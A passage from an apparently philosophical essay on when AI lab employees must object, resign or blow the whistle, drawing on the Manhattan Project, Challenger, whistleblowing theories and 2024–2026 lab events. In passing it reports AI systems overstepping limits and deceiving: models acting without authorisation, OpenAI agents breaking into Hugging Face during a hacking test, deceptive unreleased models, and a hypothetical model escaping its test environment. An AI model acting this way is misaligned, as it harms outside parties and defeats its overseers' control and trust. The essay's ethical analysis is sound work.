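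The petition put its signatories on record, and anyone can now look up their names and job titles. But it did not offset any of their work on the bomb. By July 1945 the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work for the project, so a threat from them to stop work would hardly have delayed anything.

It would be unfair to hold Groves's obstruction against the scientists. They knew about a danger that the public had never heard of, and they told the officials whom wartime secrecy allowed them to tell. Doing so partly met the duties their earlier work had created. Their warning also increased other people's responsibility. Groves can be blamed for keeping the petition from Truman, though Truman can't be blamed for ignoring a petition he never saw.

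### Objections backed by a threat to leave

Unlike Szilard, George Shultz, President Reagan's Secretary of State, had no trouble getting a hearing. He objected to selling arms to Iran in August 1985 and again, forcefully, that December. He then "distanced" himself from what followed, according to the official inquiry, quoted in Brown University's account of the affair. He threatened to resign over a different matter, a plan to make officials take lie-detector tests, and got his way. Thompson and the political theorist Amy Gutmann criticised him for threatening to resign when his personal honour was at stake but not over "national blackmail and violations of democratic principles".

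The lie-detector episode makes it harder for Shultz to say he had done all he could about the arms sales. A second threat might still have failed, since Reagan probably cared much more about freeing American hostages than about testing his staff. But it seems odd that Shultz used his strongest means of persuasion on the smaller issue.

Officials can also threaten to resign together, and Clark (2022) thinks joint action is most powerful when a group of senior officials does this. Clark's *Should We Stay or Should We Go* reports that more than 100 federal officials resigned on principle during Donald Trump's first administration, many of them together.

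OpenAI's staff went much further in November 2023, when most of them threatened to leave and got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive. The threat had no obvious benefit for safety, but it is good evidence that employees can overrule the people who formally control a lab, whatever their purpose.

Lab employees will find it harder to plead that they have no influence if they could act together. One engineer may be unable to stop a training run, but 50 might be able to. Thompson argues, in Dobel's account, that people who know of a wrong but lack the power to change it are still obliged to try to persuade others. For the engineer, that might mean finding out which colleagues would stop work with her.

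### Dissent that managers welcome

In July 2026, employees across the frontier labs published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had more than 1,100 signatories at launch and later 1,386. The letter is an unusual form of dissent because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed its call for tools to slow automated AI development.

Hirschman would still call the letter "voice", because its signatories were trying to change something. But the endorsements could mean either that the staff had persuaded their managers or that the letter asked for nothing the managers objected to. A lab can sincerely support building a way to slow the whole industry while still training its own next model as fast as it can.

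The companies' later actions support both readings. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly because of growing concern, while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. But OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable released model. The letter may have helped bring about a pause, though the incidents also gave the companies an obvious reason for one.

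Signing a letter that the employer approves of carries little risk, so a signature is weak evidence of what the employee would refuse to do. But even a letter that managers welcome can make possible a later one that they don't. Suppose each of 100 engineers would refuse to work on a dangerous training run if at least 40 others refused too. Each thinks she is almost alone, so they all carry on. If 60 of them then see one another's names on a public letter, they know whom to ask about refusing, though they still don't know who would do it. This benefit could disappear if managers' approval makes the critics less willing to object.

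Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks went further that September by publicly confirming parts of Jacob Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic. It is difficult for a company to dismiss a departing researcher as an alarmist when its own head of alignment science says the researcher is right. Marks added that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and no reliable way to align the models. In the posts Nolan quotes, neither man asks Anthropic to stop anything or says what he will do if it carries on.

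Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is right, then on Thompson's view the people at the labs who worry most also tend to be the most responsible, because senior employees know more and have more power to act. That includes Hubinger and Marks. Given their statements, they can't claim ignorance, so the case for their staying has to rest on how their work affects the risk.

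The insiders who told Axios in late November 2026 about deceptive unreleased models were more specific about the danger. But they spoke anonymously, so none of them could back the complaint with a threat to leave.

### Whether labs fear losing their staff

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks public pressure on AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort. He wants staff to object loudly and sometimes to resign and speak out, alongside journalists and outside experts. He says this works because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies fear that staff who come to see them as the bad guys will leave and put off new recruits. He also thinks events are moving too fast to wait for legislation.

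One of Wiblin's examples is a federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted and was quietly showing around. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could ask for an order to halt the training of a dangerous model, only one federal court could grant it, and the order would lapse after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden most of the main state laws on AI. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state law, though Wiblin notes that the changes it described would still not let states halt training themselves.

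This is fairly weak evidence that labs give way to their staff. Much of the criticism came from outside Anthropic, and the company had made only a partial concession. Wiblin also complains that Anthropic promoted the bill privately, which made it hard for insiders to object. Employees can't object to a plan they don't know about, even if the company is afraid of losing them.

OpenAI's retreat over its silence agreements in 2024 fits his account better. The company dropped the clause within a week, after press reports, leaked documents and awkward questions from staff. The effects of these pressures are hard to separate, but Wiblin expects them to work together. The November 2023 threat is the clearest sign that a lab can fear losing its staff, though they were not asking for more caution.

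Other cases count against his view. When Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team within days. In 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, which it would be unlikely to do if it feared losing every such researcher.

The cost of meeting each demand may help reconcile these cases. Suppose an ordinary resignation costs a lab $2 million in recruitment and lost work, and delaying a release by a month costs $500 million. Managers who cared only about money would delay the release if they expected more than 250 people to leave otherwise. If losing a hard-to-replace researcher costs $50 million, 11 such resignations would be enough. Deleting a clause from a contract costs almost nothing, so a much smaller revolt could achieve it.

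The numbers are invented, and managers who share the staff's fears might give way sooner. But on this account, staff pressure is most likely to win cheap reforms and least likely to stop a profitable training run, unless many people join in or a few are very hard to replace. We can't tell from the public record how often it works overall, because outsiders don't hear about most of the objections that managers quietly accept or ignore.

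### When dissent counts

Dissent seems to count for more when it is specific, reaches someone who can act, and carries a consequence if they ignore it.

| | Specific request | Reached someone who could act | Consequence if ignored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, June 1945 | Demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city | Apparently | None | The Interim Committee confirmed its decision |
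| Szilard petition, July 1945 | Do not use the bomb on Japan as planned | No | None | Groves held it back |
| Shultz on arms sales, 1985 | Do not sell arms to Iran | Yes | None | The sales went ahead |
| OpenAI staff, November 2023 | Bring back Altman | Yes | Most staff would leave | Altman returned |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Build tools to slow AI development | Yes | None stated | The labs endorsed it, and some training paused |
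| Hubinger and Marks, September 2026 | None stated | Yes | None stated | Unclear |

The OpenAI threat is the only case in which the objectors said what they would do if refused, and the only one in which they clearly won their main demand. Six famous cases can't establish a rule, but Shultz's success over the lie-detector tests also suggests that objections are more likely to succeed when they come with a stated consequence.

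An objection is more useful when it asks a manager for something specific than when it only complains that the lab is reckless. If an employee asks her to postpone a release until an outside team has repeated the deception tests, she can grant or refuse the request, and if she refuses, she can't later say that nobody told her. An objector can also ask for a change in how the lab makes decisions. Thompson recommends giving particular people the job of monitoring an organisation's structure and correcting its defects, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. He wants these overseers to be both independent and well informed, but admits this is difficult because much of what they need to know comes from friends on the inside.

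A specific request achieves nothing if someone like Groves doesn't pass it on, so an objector may have to try another route. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force budget analyst who exposed cost overruns on the C-5A transport plane, kept going after he was harassed and transferred. Dobel uses him as an example of someone whose responsibility extended beyond his job description.

The consequence bears most directly on complicity. Suppose the teacher says she won't drive if the water is above the jetty. The head may find another driver, and the trip may be just as dangerous, but the teacher will have had no part in it. An engineer could similarly threaten to refuse to start a run, withhold her signature from a safety report, take the matter to the board or resign unless the lab meets a condition. Until the lab answers, she intends to take part only if it meets that condition, which is a different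 intention from the one that made her accountable on Kutz's theory. If the lab refuses and she starts the run anyway, she again has the intention that made her accountable, and her managers will take her next threat less seriously.

Some employees can't credibly threaten anything. A junior engineer whose visa depends on her job may have little choice but to make a precise objection to someone senior and keep working. Her code will still be part of the model, but on Thompson's view she was less responsible to begin with because she had less power. A chief scientist who makes the same objection and keeps working has done far less than he could.

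## When public warning is permitted or required

An employee whose managers have ignored her objection can still warn the public. She may have to break a promise of confidentiality to do so, and she may be wrong about the danger. Philosophers disagree about when she may speak and when she must, mainly because they disagree about whether whistleblowing is meant to prevent harm, avoid complicity or keep an organisation answerable.

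### Preventing harm

The business ethicist Richard De George wrote about engineers and other workers who learn that their company's product is unsafe. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* describes his framework as the standard one in business ethics. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes a version in which a worker may go public if three conditions hold:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
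2. She has told her superiors about her concerns.
3. If her immediate superiors did not satisfy her, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

She has a duty to go public only if two further conditions hold:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company's policy is wrong.
5. She has strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

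The clerk who sold tickets for the overloaded ferry could meet all five conditions. She can complain to her manager and then to the directors. If they ignore her, she can show the passengers the ticket ledger and the builder's certificate that limits the boat to 500, and most of them would get off. An AI researcher will find the fourth condition much harder to meet, because no certificate sets a safe limit on a model's capabilities, and reasonable people can read the same test results and disagree about whether the lab should stop.

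The fifth condition is harder still. Suppose a researcher thinks a training run has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that her warning has a 1 percent chance of stopping it. By her figures, the warning would save 80,000 lives in expectation. But a 1 percent chance is not strong evidence that the warning will work, so De George would not require her to give it. That seems too lenient if her figures are right, but she has little evidence for them. And if tiny probabilities could create duties, anyone with a frightening enough theory would have to publish their employer's secrets.

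De George's third condition also takes time to meet. If the ferry leaves in an hour, nobody would expect the clerk to wait for next week's board meeting. An engineer who learns of a dangerous training run a few days before it starts is in a similar position, so it seems fairer to ask her to try only the channels that could still stop it.

Some writers on engineering hold that once the conditions for permissible whistleblowing are met, the engineer is also obliged to blow the whistle. *Whistle-blowing and morality* cites a textbook by Martin and Schinzinger (2005) that takes this view. Writers who agree tend to point to the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose first rule puts the public's safety ahead of duty to the employer. Most AI researchers have not signed up to any such code, though it is hard to see why the public's claim to a warning should depend on that.

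### Avoiding complicity

In January 1986, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers at Morton Thiokol that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle's booster rockets fail. They overruled him, and the next day the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven. Boisjoly later told a presidential commission what had happened. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) tests his own new theory of whistleblowing against this testimony. He thinks we need a new theory because the standard one, which is much like De George's, conflicts with what we know about whistleblowers.

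He calls the first conflict the paradox of burden. The standard theory treats whistleblowing as a duty to prevent serious harm when doing so requires little sacrifice, like a duty to pull a child out of a shallow pond. But whistleblowers often lose their jobs and sometimes their careers.

The paradox of missing harm is that many whistleblowers reveal wrongs that threaten nobody with harm in the ordinary sense. When Boisjoly testified, the Challenger crew were already dead, but he could still prevent a false record of why they died. Davis thinks that calling a false record a harm would make the word mean little more than "wrong".

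The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn about, so few would be justified if they first needed good evidence that their warning would work.

Davis therefore bases the duty on complicity. He observes that whistleblowers are "generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal", in a passage that Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes. On his theory, a person must reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone who can act for it, when:

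1. What she would reveal comes from her work for an organisation.
2. She is a voluntary member of that organisation.
3. She believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing serious moral wrong.
4. She believes that her work will contribute to the wrong if she does not reveal what she knows.
5. She has good grounds for both beliefs.
6. Both beliefs are true.

This handles all three paradoxes. People must sacrifice more to avoid doing wrong than to help strangers. The ferry clerk must therefore stop selling tickets even if she loses her job, but a passer-by doesn't have to give up his job to warn the passengers. The wrong also doesn't have to threaten to harm anyone, and the warning doesn't have to succeed.

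Defenders of the standard theory think Davis has misread both the theory and his examples. For instance, Boisjoly's testimony could still have prevented harm, because NASA had other shuttles that used the same seals. Defenders can also argue that the theory only covers cases where a duty to warn certainly exists, so it doesn't rule out warning in other cases.

Davis's theory also has a gap. A decorator who sees the ticket ledger while repainting the ferry office contributes nothing to the overloading, so on Davis's conditions he has no duty to tell anyone, even though one phone call might save hundreds of people. Davis could reply that the decorator has an ordinary duty to rescue, separate from the duty to blow the whistle. That seems right, but it means a lab employee may have both duties, and escaping one would not release her from the other.

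It is also unclear how revealing a wrong would end anyone's complicity in it. If the chemist tells a newspaper about the solvent and the plant carries on, the process she redesigned still adds 5 kilograms a day. Davis allows for this, because his fourth condition requires only that her work will contribute if she stays silent, not that it will stop contributing if she speaks. In such cases, speaking up looks more like meeting a duty her contribution created than avoiding complicity.

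### Keeping the organisation answerable

Davis and De George both treat whistleblowing as something an individual does after an organisation has failed. The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola argue that it can also be part of how an organisation works. Their *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019) sorts existing theories into two families. "Extrema Ratio" theories treat whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of conscience, while "Deontic" theories treat it as an ordinary duty that helps an organisation correct itself. Their earlier book, *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018), argues that an individual act of dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty, and that whistleblowing is a duty only as part of an institution's practices of public accountability.

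Their argument, as Jing explains it in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, starts from the roles people hold in an organisation. Each role depends on the others, so the organisation can function only if everyone does their job properly. One person's wrongdoing is therefore a failure of the whole organisation, and the other members have a duty to help correct it.

Suppose a lab's rules bar it from releasing a model until its testers have reported on whether the model deceives people, and a manager deletes two pages of the report before it reaches the board. The tester who wrote those pages relied on the manager to pass them on, and the board relied on both. On this account, she should report the deletion because of the job she holds. She doesn't have to show that the release would hurt anyone or that her own work made her complicit.

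Jing objects that this relies on organisations that are already transparent and work well, and that it doesn't fit secretive ones such as the KGB or the CIA. Ceva's book with Maria Paola Ferretti, *Political Corruption*, has drawn related objections. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* argues that disclosure should remain a last resort, and that people lower in a hierarchy have less power to resist wrongdoing and so less responsibility for it.

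The account is also hard to apply to AI labs because the alleged wrong may not involve anyone breaking a rule. If a lab's owners, board and managers all want it to race, a researcher who exposes the race isn't correcting a malfunction. She might reply by appealing to the lab's stated purpose. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so someone there could argue that reckless racing is a failure by the company's own standard. This argument would be harder to make at a lab whose only stated aim was profit.

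### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking the labs to let staff speak about risks.

| | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | None | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Daniel Ziegler | 2 |
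| Google DeepMind, current | Neel Nanda, formerly of Anthropic | None |
| Google DeepMind, former | Ramana Kumar | None |

All four people who signed the letter while still working at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests that they took the risk of retaliation seriously. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

The signatories said they believed in AI's potential benefits, but listed risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction. They argued that the companies know much about these risks that the public does not, have only weak obligations to tell governments, and have none to tell civil society. Staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account until governments oversee them effectively. Ordinary whistleblower protections don't help much, because they focus on illegal activity and the law does not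 yet cover many of the risks.

The letter asked companies to commit to four things:

1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. They will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
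3. They will support open criticism, including criticism in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. They will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request is the most radical. The signatories think staff should be free to go to the public until their company has an adequate anonymous process, but they concede that staff should use that process first once it exists. This is close to De George's third condition, except that here staff don't have to go to the company first if it hasn't built a channel that people can trust.

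OpenAI defended its safety record and pointed to its anonymous hotline for staff and its board's safety committee. Neither quite met the second request, because both were part of the company staff might want to complain about.

A common criticism was that the letter revealed very little. Platformer asked in a headline that week what the whistleblowers weren't saying. The letter does not describe any specific test, model or decision. Its signatories had an obvious reply, because their complaint was that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving details. An employee who reports being prevented from warning the public doesn't also have to prove that there is a danger.

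The reply is only partly convincing, because some signatories did make specific claims. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Readers can check a claim like that, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. Readers of the letter itself have to trust that the signatories have more to tell.

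The companies have since partly met some of the requests. OpenAI had already changed its exit terms, and Anthropic changed its own later that year, which covers much of the first request at those two labs. Staff also have internal channels, which California law now requires large developers to provide, but no lab seems to have announced a verifiably anonymous route that reaches its board, regulators and an outside body.

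Progress on the third request is harder to judge. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks criticised the state of safety research in public and kept their jobs at Anthropic, but OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, which may discourage others. No lab appears to have met the fourth request. It would require a lab to give up the most, since the lab would have to tolerate people publishing its confidential information.

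### Whether Jacob Coxon blew a whistle

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on 8 September 2026, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards AI that improves itself, and that the people building it sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He called for labs to coordinate, and said preventing a global race might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He urged researchers at the labs to consider whether to carry on quietly or call for different conditions.

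An Axios headline the next day called him a whistleblower, which is an odd term for someone warning about something that hadn't happened yet. He told Mills in the article that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight.

*Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes the business ethicist John Boatright, who defines whistleblowing partly as the "voluntary release of non-public information". Most of Coxon's post would not meet this part of the definition. Anyone could have known that the labs were racing, and an outsider could also judge this irresponsible.

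One part of the post does seem to pass. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers phrase their fears carefully in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear privately. If an anaesthetist resigned from a hospital and said that most of its surgeons wouldn't let their own children have the heart operation they perform, parents would want to know, even if she didn't report any botched operations. Coxon's claim is information of this kind, and outsiders couldn't easily have got it elsewhere.

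It is also hard to verify. Kumar and Santoro argue in *A Justification of Whistleblowing* that a disclosure should be as informative as possible for its audience, contain nothing the whistleblower knows to be false, and leave out anything that lacks adequate evidence. They were writing about government secrets, but the standard makes sense for companies too. Coxon published no messages or documents, and naming the people who had confided in him would have exposed them. Hubinger and Marks supplied some of the missing evidence when they publicly backed parts of his account.

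Kumar and Santoro also suggest a rough test of intent, based on whether the whistleblower expects to risk more than she stands to gain. Coxon quit two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he seems to pass, although he may have valued the attention. Passing the test shows that he was probably sincere, but it is little evidence that he was right.

Davis's six conditions give a mixed result for both warnings.

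| Davis's condition | Right to Warn signatories | Coxon |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge comes from work | Partly, though the press had already exposed OpenAI's silence agreements | Yes, for what colleagues said in private |
| Voluntary member | 5 of the 13 | No, he had resigned that day |
| Believes the organisation is doing serious wrong | Some probably did | Yes |
| Believes own work will contribute if silent | Not stated | Not stated, but plausible |
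| Has good grounds for both beliefs | Depends on the signatory | Disputed |
| Both beliefs are true | Unknown | Unknown |

The third condition is the hardest for the signatories to meet. The letter asks for a way to raise concerns and doesn't accuse any particular company of serious wrongdoing, so someone could sign it while thinking that their own lab behaves well. Nanda may have thought this about Google DeepMind. If he did, Davis would say that Nanda had no duty to blow the whistle and that the letter was simply a good idea.

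Under Davis's sixth condition, an employee has a duty to speak only if the lab really is doing wrong. People who disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about who has the duty, and nobody can settle the question in time. Coxon can act only on the fifth condition, that he has good grounds for his beliefs. If those beliefs turn out to be false, then on Davis's theory he never had a duty to speak, but it would be hard to blame him for thinking he did.

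Coxon's post does not mention taking his concerns to Anthropic's managers or board, which raises another question under De George's conditions. For most safety complaints this would be a serious omission. Internal channels give managers a chance to learn about a danger, but Coxon thought that people at Anthropic already understood the stakes and carried on, so it is less clear what an internal complaint would have achieved. He could still have asked managers for something specific, and a refusal would have strengthened his public case.

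So Coxon mostly gave an expert opinion and some testimony about what his colleagues believe. Such a warning can be valuable without revealing a secret, but readers then have to judge it by the speaker's expertise and honesty because they can check little else.

### Whether the duty ends with the job

Coxon had left Anthropic by the time he posted, and eight of the 13 Right to Warn signatories had left the lab they warned about or last worked for. Under a literal reading of Davis's second condition, none of these former employees had a duty to speak.

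The duty to warn can't simply end when an employee leaves. If it did, someone who discovered something terrible could resign the next day and owe nobody a warning. Boatright's definition of whistleblowing covers former members, as does Near and Miceli's. More importantly, the reason behind Davis's theory still applies. Davis's fourth condition is that a person's work will contribute to the wrong, and that work may continue to contribute for years after the person has left.

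It seems better to ask whether the person *was* a voluntary member when she did the work. A former engineer who meets the other conditions would then have a duty for as long as the lab uses her code in the wrongdoing. The duty would weaken as her remaining contribution shrinks. Her knowledge also goes out of date, so a researcher who left in 2024 may have little to add about a model the lab trained in 2026.

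The organisational account applies less easily to former staff. In *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, Bocchiola and Ceva describe whistleblowing as part of an ethics of office and would entrust institutional oversight primarily to an institution's members. Someone who has left no longer holds an office. But labs expect former staff to keep confidences they acquired in office, and it would be strange if only the duties that suit the company survived. A tester who learns after leaving that her manager deleted two pages of her report seems to owe the board the truth as much as she would have while employed.

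### Three other public resignations

In 2026, three other researchers publicly explained their departures. Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic, published a resignation letter in February. Zoë Hitzig, an economist and former OpenAI researcher, explained hers in the New York Times the same month. David Robinson explained why he left OpenAI in The Atlantic in October.

| | Main concern | What it revealed | What it asked for |
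|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma, Anthropic | A world in peril from AI, bioweapons and other connected crises | That he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to act on one's values | Nothing specific from Anthropic |
| Hitzig, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | Little that was secret, since OpenAI had announced the adverts | Other ways to fund the service, or independent control over users' data |
| Robinson, OpenAI | Inadequate precautions | His judgement as someone who had worked on safety there | Safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation |
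| Coxon, Anthropic | A race to self-improving AI | What colleagues feared in private | Coordination, and perhaps a temporary ban on improving capabilities |

Hitzig made the most practical requests. She argued that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that adverts based on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. OpenAI could accept or refuse her proposals without first agreeing about superintelligence. But she was warning about manipulation rather than catastrophe, so we can learn little from her resignation about how a lab would respond to a specific request about extinction.

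Sharma's letter is closest to the kind of protest Thomas Hill defended, because it dissociates him from something without demanding that it change. He wrote that he planned to study poetry, and he didn't accuse Anthropic of any particular wrong. Readers would have learned almost nothing from it about whether Anthropic's safeguards work. Outsiders can't tell whether he had nothing alarming to reveal about them or felt bound by confidentiality.

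Robinson's comparison with other dangerous industries gives regulators a starting point. Airlines must report certain incidents and let independent investigators examine crashes, and a law could require much the same of AI labs. None of the four resignations revealed a document, a failed test or a broken rule. That may be because the labs are mostly following their own rules, or because people who leave take confidentiality seriously and discuss only what they consider safe.

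### What followed Coxon's post

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

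Coxon may not deserve the credit, because much had already happened. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 26 August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Both companies had also endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, the staff letter of July. Coxon wrote in the post that the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs more viable.

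The strength of the timing as evidence depends on what would have happened without him. Suppose we start with a 20 percent chance that a viral resignation can prompt a chief executive to make such a call, and that if it can, there is a 50 percent chance he will do so within four days. If there was only a 3 percent chance of Amodei publishing in those four days anyway, the timing raises our 20 percent to about 80 percent. If the Hugging Face attack had already raised the chance of his publishing anyway to 30 percent, the timing raises our 20 percent to only about 30 percent. The higher chance of his publishing anyway seems more realistic after the events of that summer, though nobody outside Anthropic knows when Amodei began writing.

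Coxon's post may also have had less visible effects. It gave Hubinger and Marks an occasion to say publicly what they thought, and it may have made it more awkward for Altman to disagree with Amodei. But endorsing a slower pace is much easier than slowing down. If Coxon wanted a temporary ban on improving capabilities, an essay and a promise about evaluators fall well short of it.

### Confidentiality, security and false alarms

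Someone who breaks confidentiality usually breaks a promise. Boot (2019), in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, says scholars broadly agree that whistleblowing needs a justification, because it is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. He is writing about state secrets, where the most common objection is that a whistleblower makes a decision that belongs to elected officials, and so claims more say than other citizens have.

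That complaint has little force against someone who exposes a private lab, whose managers nobody elected. It might even count in her favour, because the people at risk have had no say in how much risk the lab takes and can hardly demand one without knowing what it is doing. The broken promise still matters, as do the colleagues who relied on it. *Confidentiality and its limits*, a textbook chapter on professional ethics, treats confidentiality as a prima facie duty, meaning one that other duties can override, and requires the threat to be credible, clear, serious and imminent. An extinction risk is as serious as a threat can be, but much of the disagreement among people at the labs is about whether it is clear and imminent.

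The security objection is stronger for AI than for most products. A researcher who publishes the method that made a model good at hacking may help someone build another, whereas few people would use the published design of a faulty brake to make more faulty brakes. Boot would require a whistleblower to reveal something in the public interest, try other remedies first and minimise harm. A whistleblower who failed the first condition would have no defence, but one who failed either of the others might still get a lighter sentence.

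An employee can often tell the public what it needs to know without revealing anything dangerous. A tester could reveal, without publishing any test questions, that her lab cut its deception tests from six weeks to four days. She could say that a model had broken out of its test environment without explaining how. This won't always work, since a lab that wants to discredit her can demand the details and then accuse her of recklessness if she provides them.

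A whistleblower may also lack important context. A tester who sees a model fail, for example, may not know that another team has since fixed the problem. The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues that leakers rarely understand the context well enough to foresee what a disclosure will do, and that in such cases they should leave the decision to officials. Kumar and Santoro reply that Sagar asks too much, because everyone who decides under uncertainty has partial information. They propose asking instead whether the whistleblower has truthful evidence of a serious wrong. They are right that nobody could meet Sagar's stricter standard, but his worry is a good reason for the tester to ask a colleague whether the problem has been fixed before she calls a journalist.

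False alarms can do lasting damage even when the person who raises them is sincere. Suppose a village has a fire bell, and each false alarm leads a tenth of the people who still respond to stop. After seven false alarms, fewer than half the village will turn out for a real fire. Repeated warnings of extinction could make the public less responsive in the same way, and people might then ignore a later employee who resigns with much better evidence.

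A warning that AI *could* kill everyone by 2030 is not proved false if everyone is still alive in 2031, because it only claimed that this was possible. Since the warner can never be proved wrong, she has less reason to be careful and her audience has less reason to listen. She would do better to add a prediction that others can check, such as what she expects the next model to do in testing or which safeguard she expects her lab to drop.

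The details that would let the public check a warning are often confidential. Leaving them out protects the lab's secrets but gives the public little to go on, and publishing them may help a rival or a criminal. The Right to Warn signatories proposed involving an independent organisation with relevant expertise, which could ease this conflict by examining the details in private and then telling the public whether to worry.

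## How much an employee must risk, and what the law protects

An employee who takes a warning outside her lab, or even to its board, may lose her job, her unvested shares and perhaps her right to live in the country. If the risk to her is great enough, it can limit her duty to speak, so that she does nothing wrong by keeping quiet. A smaller risk may only excuse her, meaning that she should have spoken but is less to blame for her silence.

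Suppose the chemist could warn the village about the solvent in its wells. If this would cost her a day's pay, she has to do it. If the plant's owner has credibly threatened to kill her, she has no such duty, and the villagers have no grounds to complain that she stayed silent. Now suppose she would lose her job and fall behind on her mortgage. She probably still ought to warn them, but few people would blame her much if she didn't. The villagers would have grounds to complain this time, and she would owe them an explanation.

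In Lepora and Goodin's terms, this kind of pressure can reduce an employee's responsibility but not how much she contributed. The risk of speaking may explain why she didn't warn anyone, but it doesn't show that her work had no part in the harm.

An employee may also lose much more by speaking out than by stopping the work. A researcher who would lose millions of dollars by publishing a warning might lose far less by moving quietly to a job outside the industry. The larger loss would then excuse her for staying silent, but it would not excuse her for doing the same work for another year.

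### Who has to bear more

Suppose a campfire spreads into dry grass. A passing hiker should call the fire service, but he needn't ruin his coat beating out the flames. The camper who lit the fire should fight it even if that ruins her coat, and her tent too if that would help. If she took every precaution and the wind changed, she should still do more than the hiker, though perhaps less than someone who had ignored a fire ban.

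In the same way, past contribution seems to increase the sacrifice an AI researcher must make. Someone who joined a lab years ago to teach programs to play video games is more like the careful camper, while someone who joined in 2026, already believing that the work might kill everyone, is more like the camper who ignored the ban.

A lab may have 2,000 employees who helped to create the danger, but one good warning may be enough, so it would be wasteful for all of them to give up their careers. It seems fairer for those who can warn most effectively with the least personal sacrifice to go first, which usually means people with savings and seniority. Losing $500,000 hardly affects someone who has $10 million, but could ruin a colleague who supports her parents. Senior staff often have more unvested equity to lose, but an executive who would still have $5 million can't credibly say that she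 couldn't afford to speak.

Whether an employee is on a work visa matters more than her savings in deciding how much she must risk. In the United States, someone on an H-1B visa who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave. Her children may have to leave their school, and she may lose years of progress towards permanent residence. These risks may be enough to release her from any duty to talk to a newspaper, but she might still have to use an anonymous channel or give her evidence to a colleague who is a citizen.

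Daniel Kokotajlo risked much more than most people would think he had to. When he refused to sign OpenAI's silence agreement, he put nearly $2 million in equity at stake (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). He eventually kept the equity, but he could not have known that he would, and what a person must risk depends on what she can reasonably expect to lose when she decides.

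### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had been urging AI companies to avoid designs that would make models harder for people to monitor.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The company's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

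OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also referred to a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the researchers' public letter. They said OpenAI had not dismissed the researchers for raising safety concerns and had never dismissed anyone for doing so. The company did not say what the sensitive information was.

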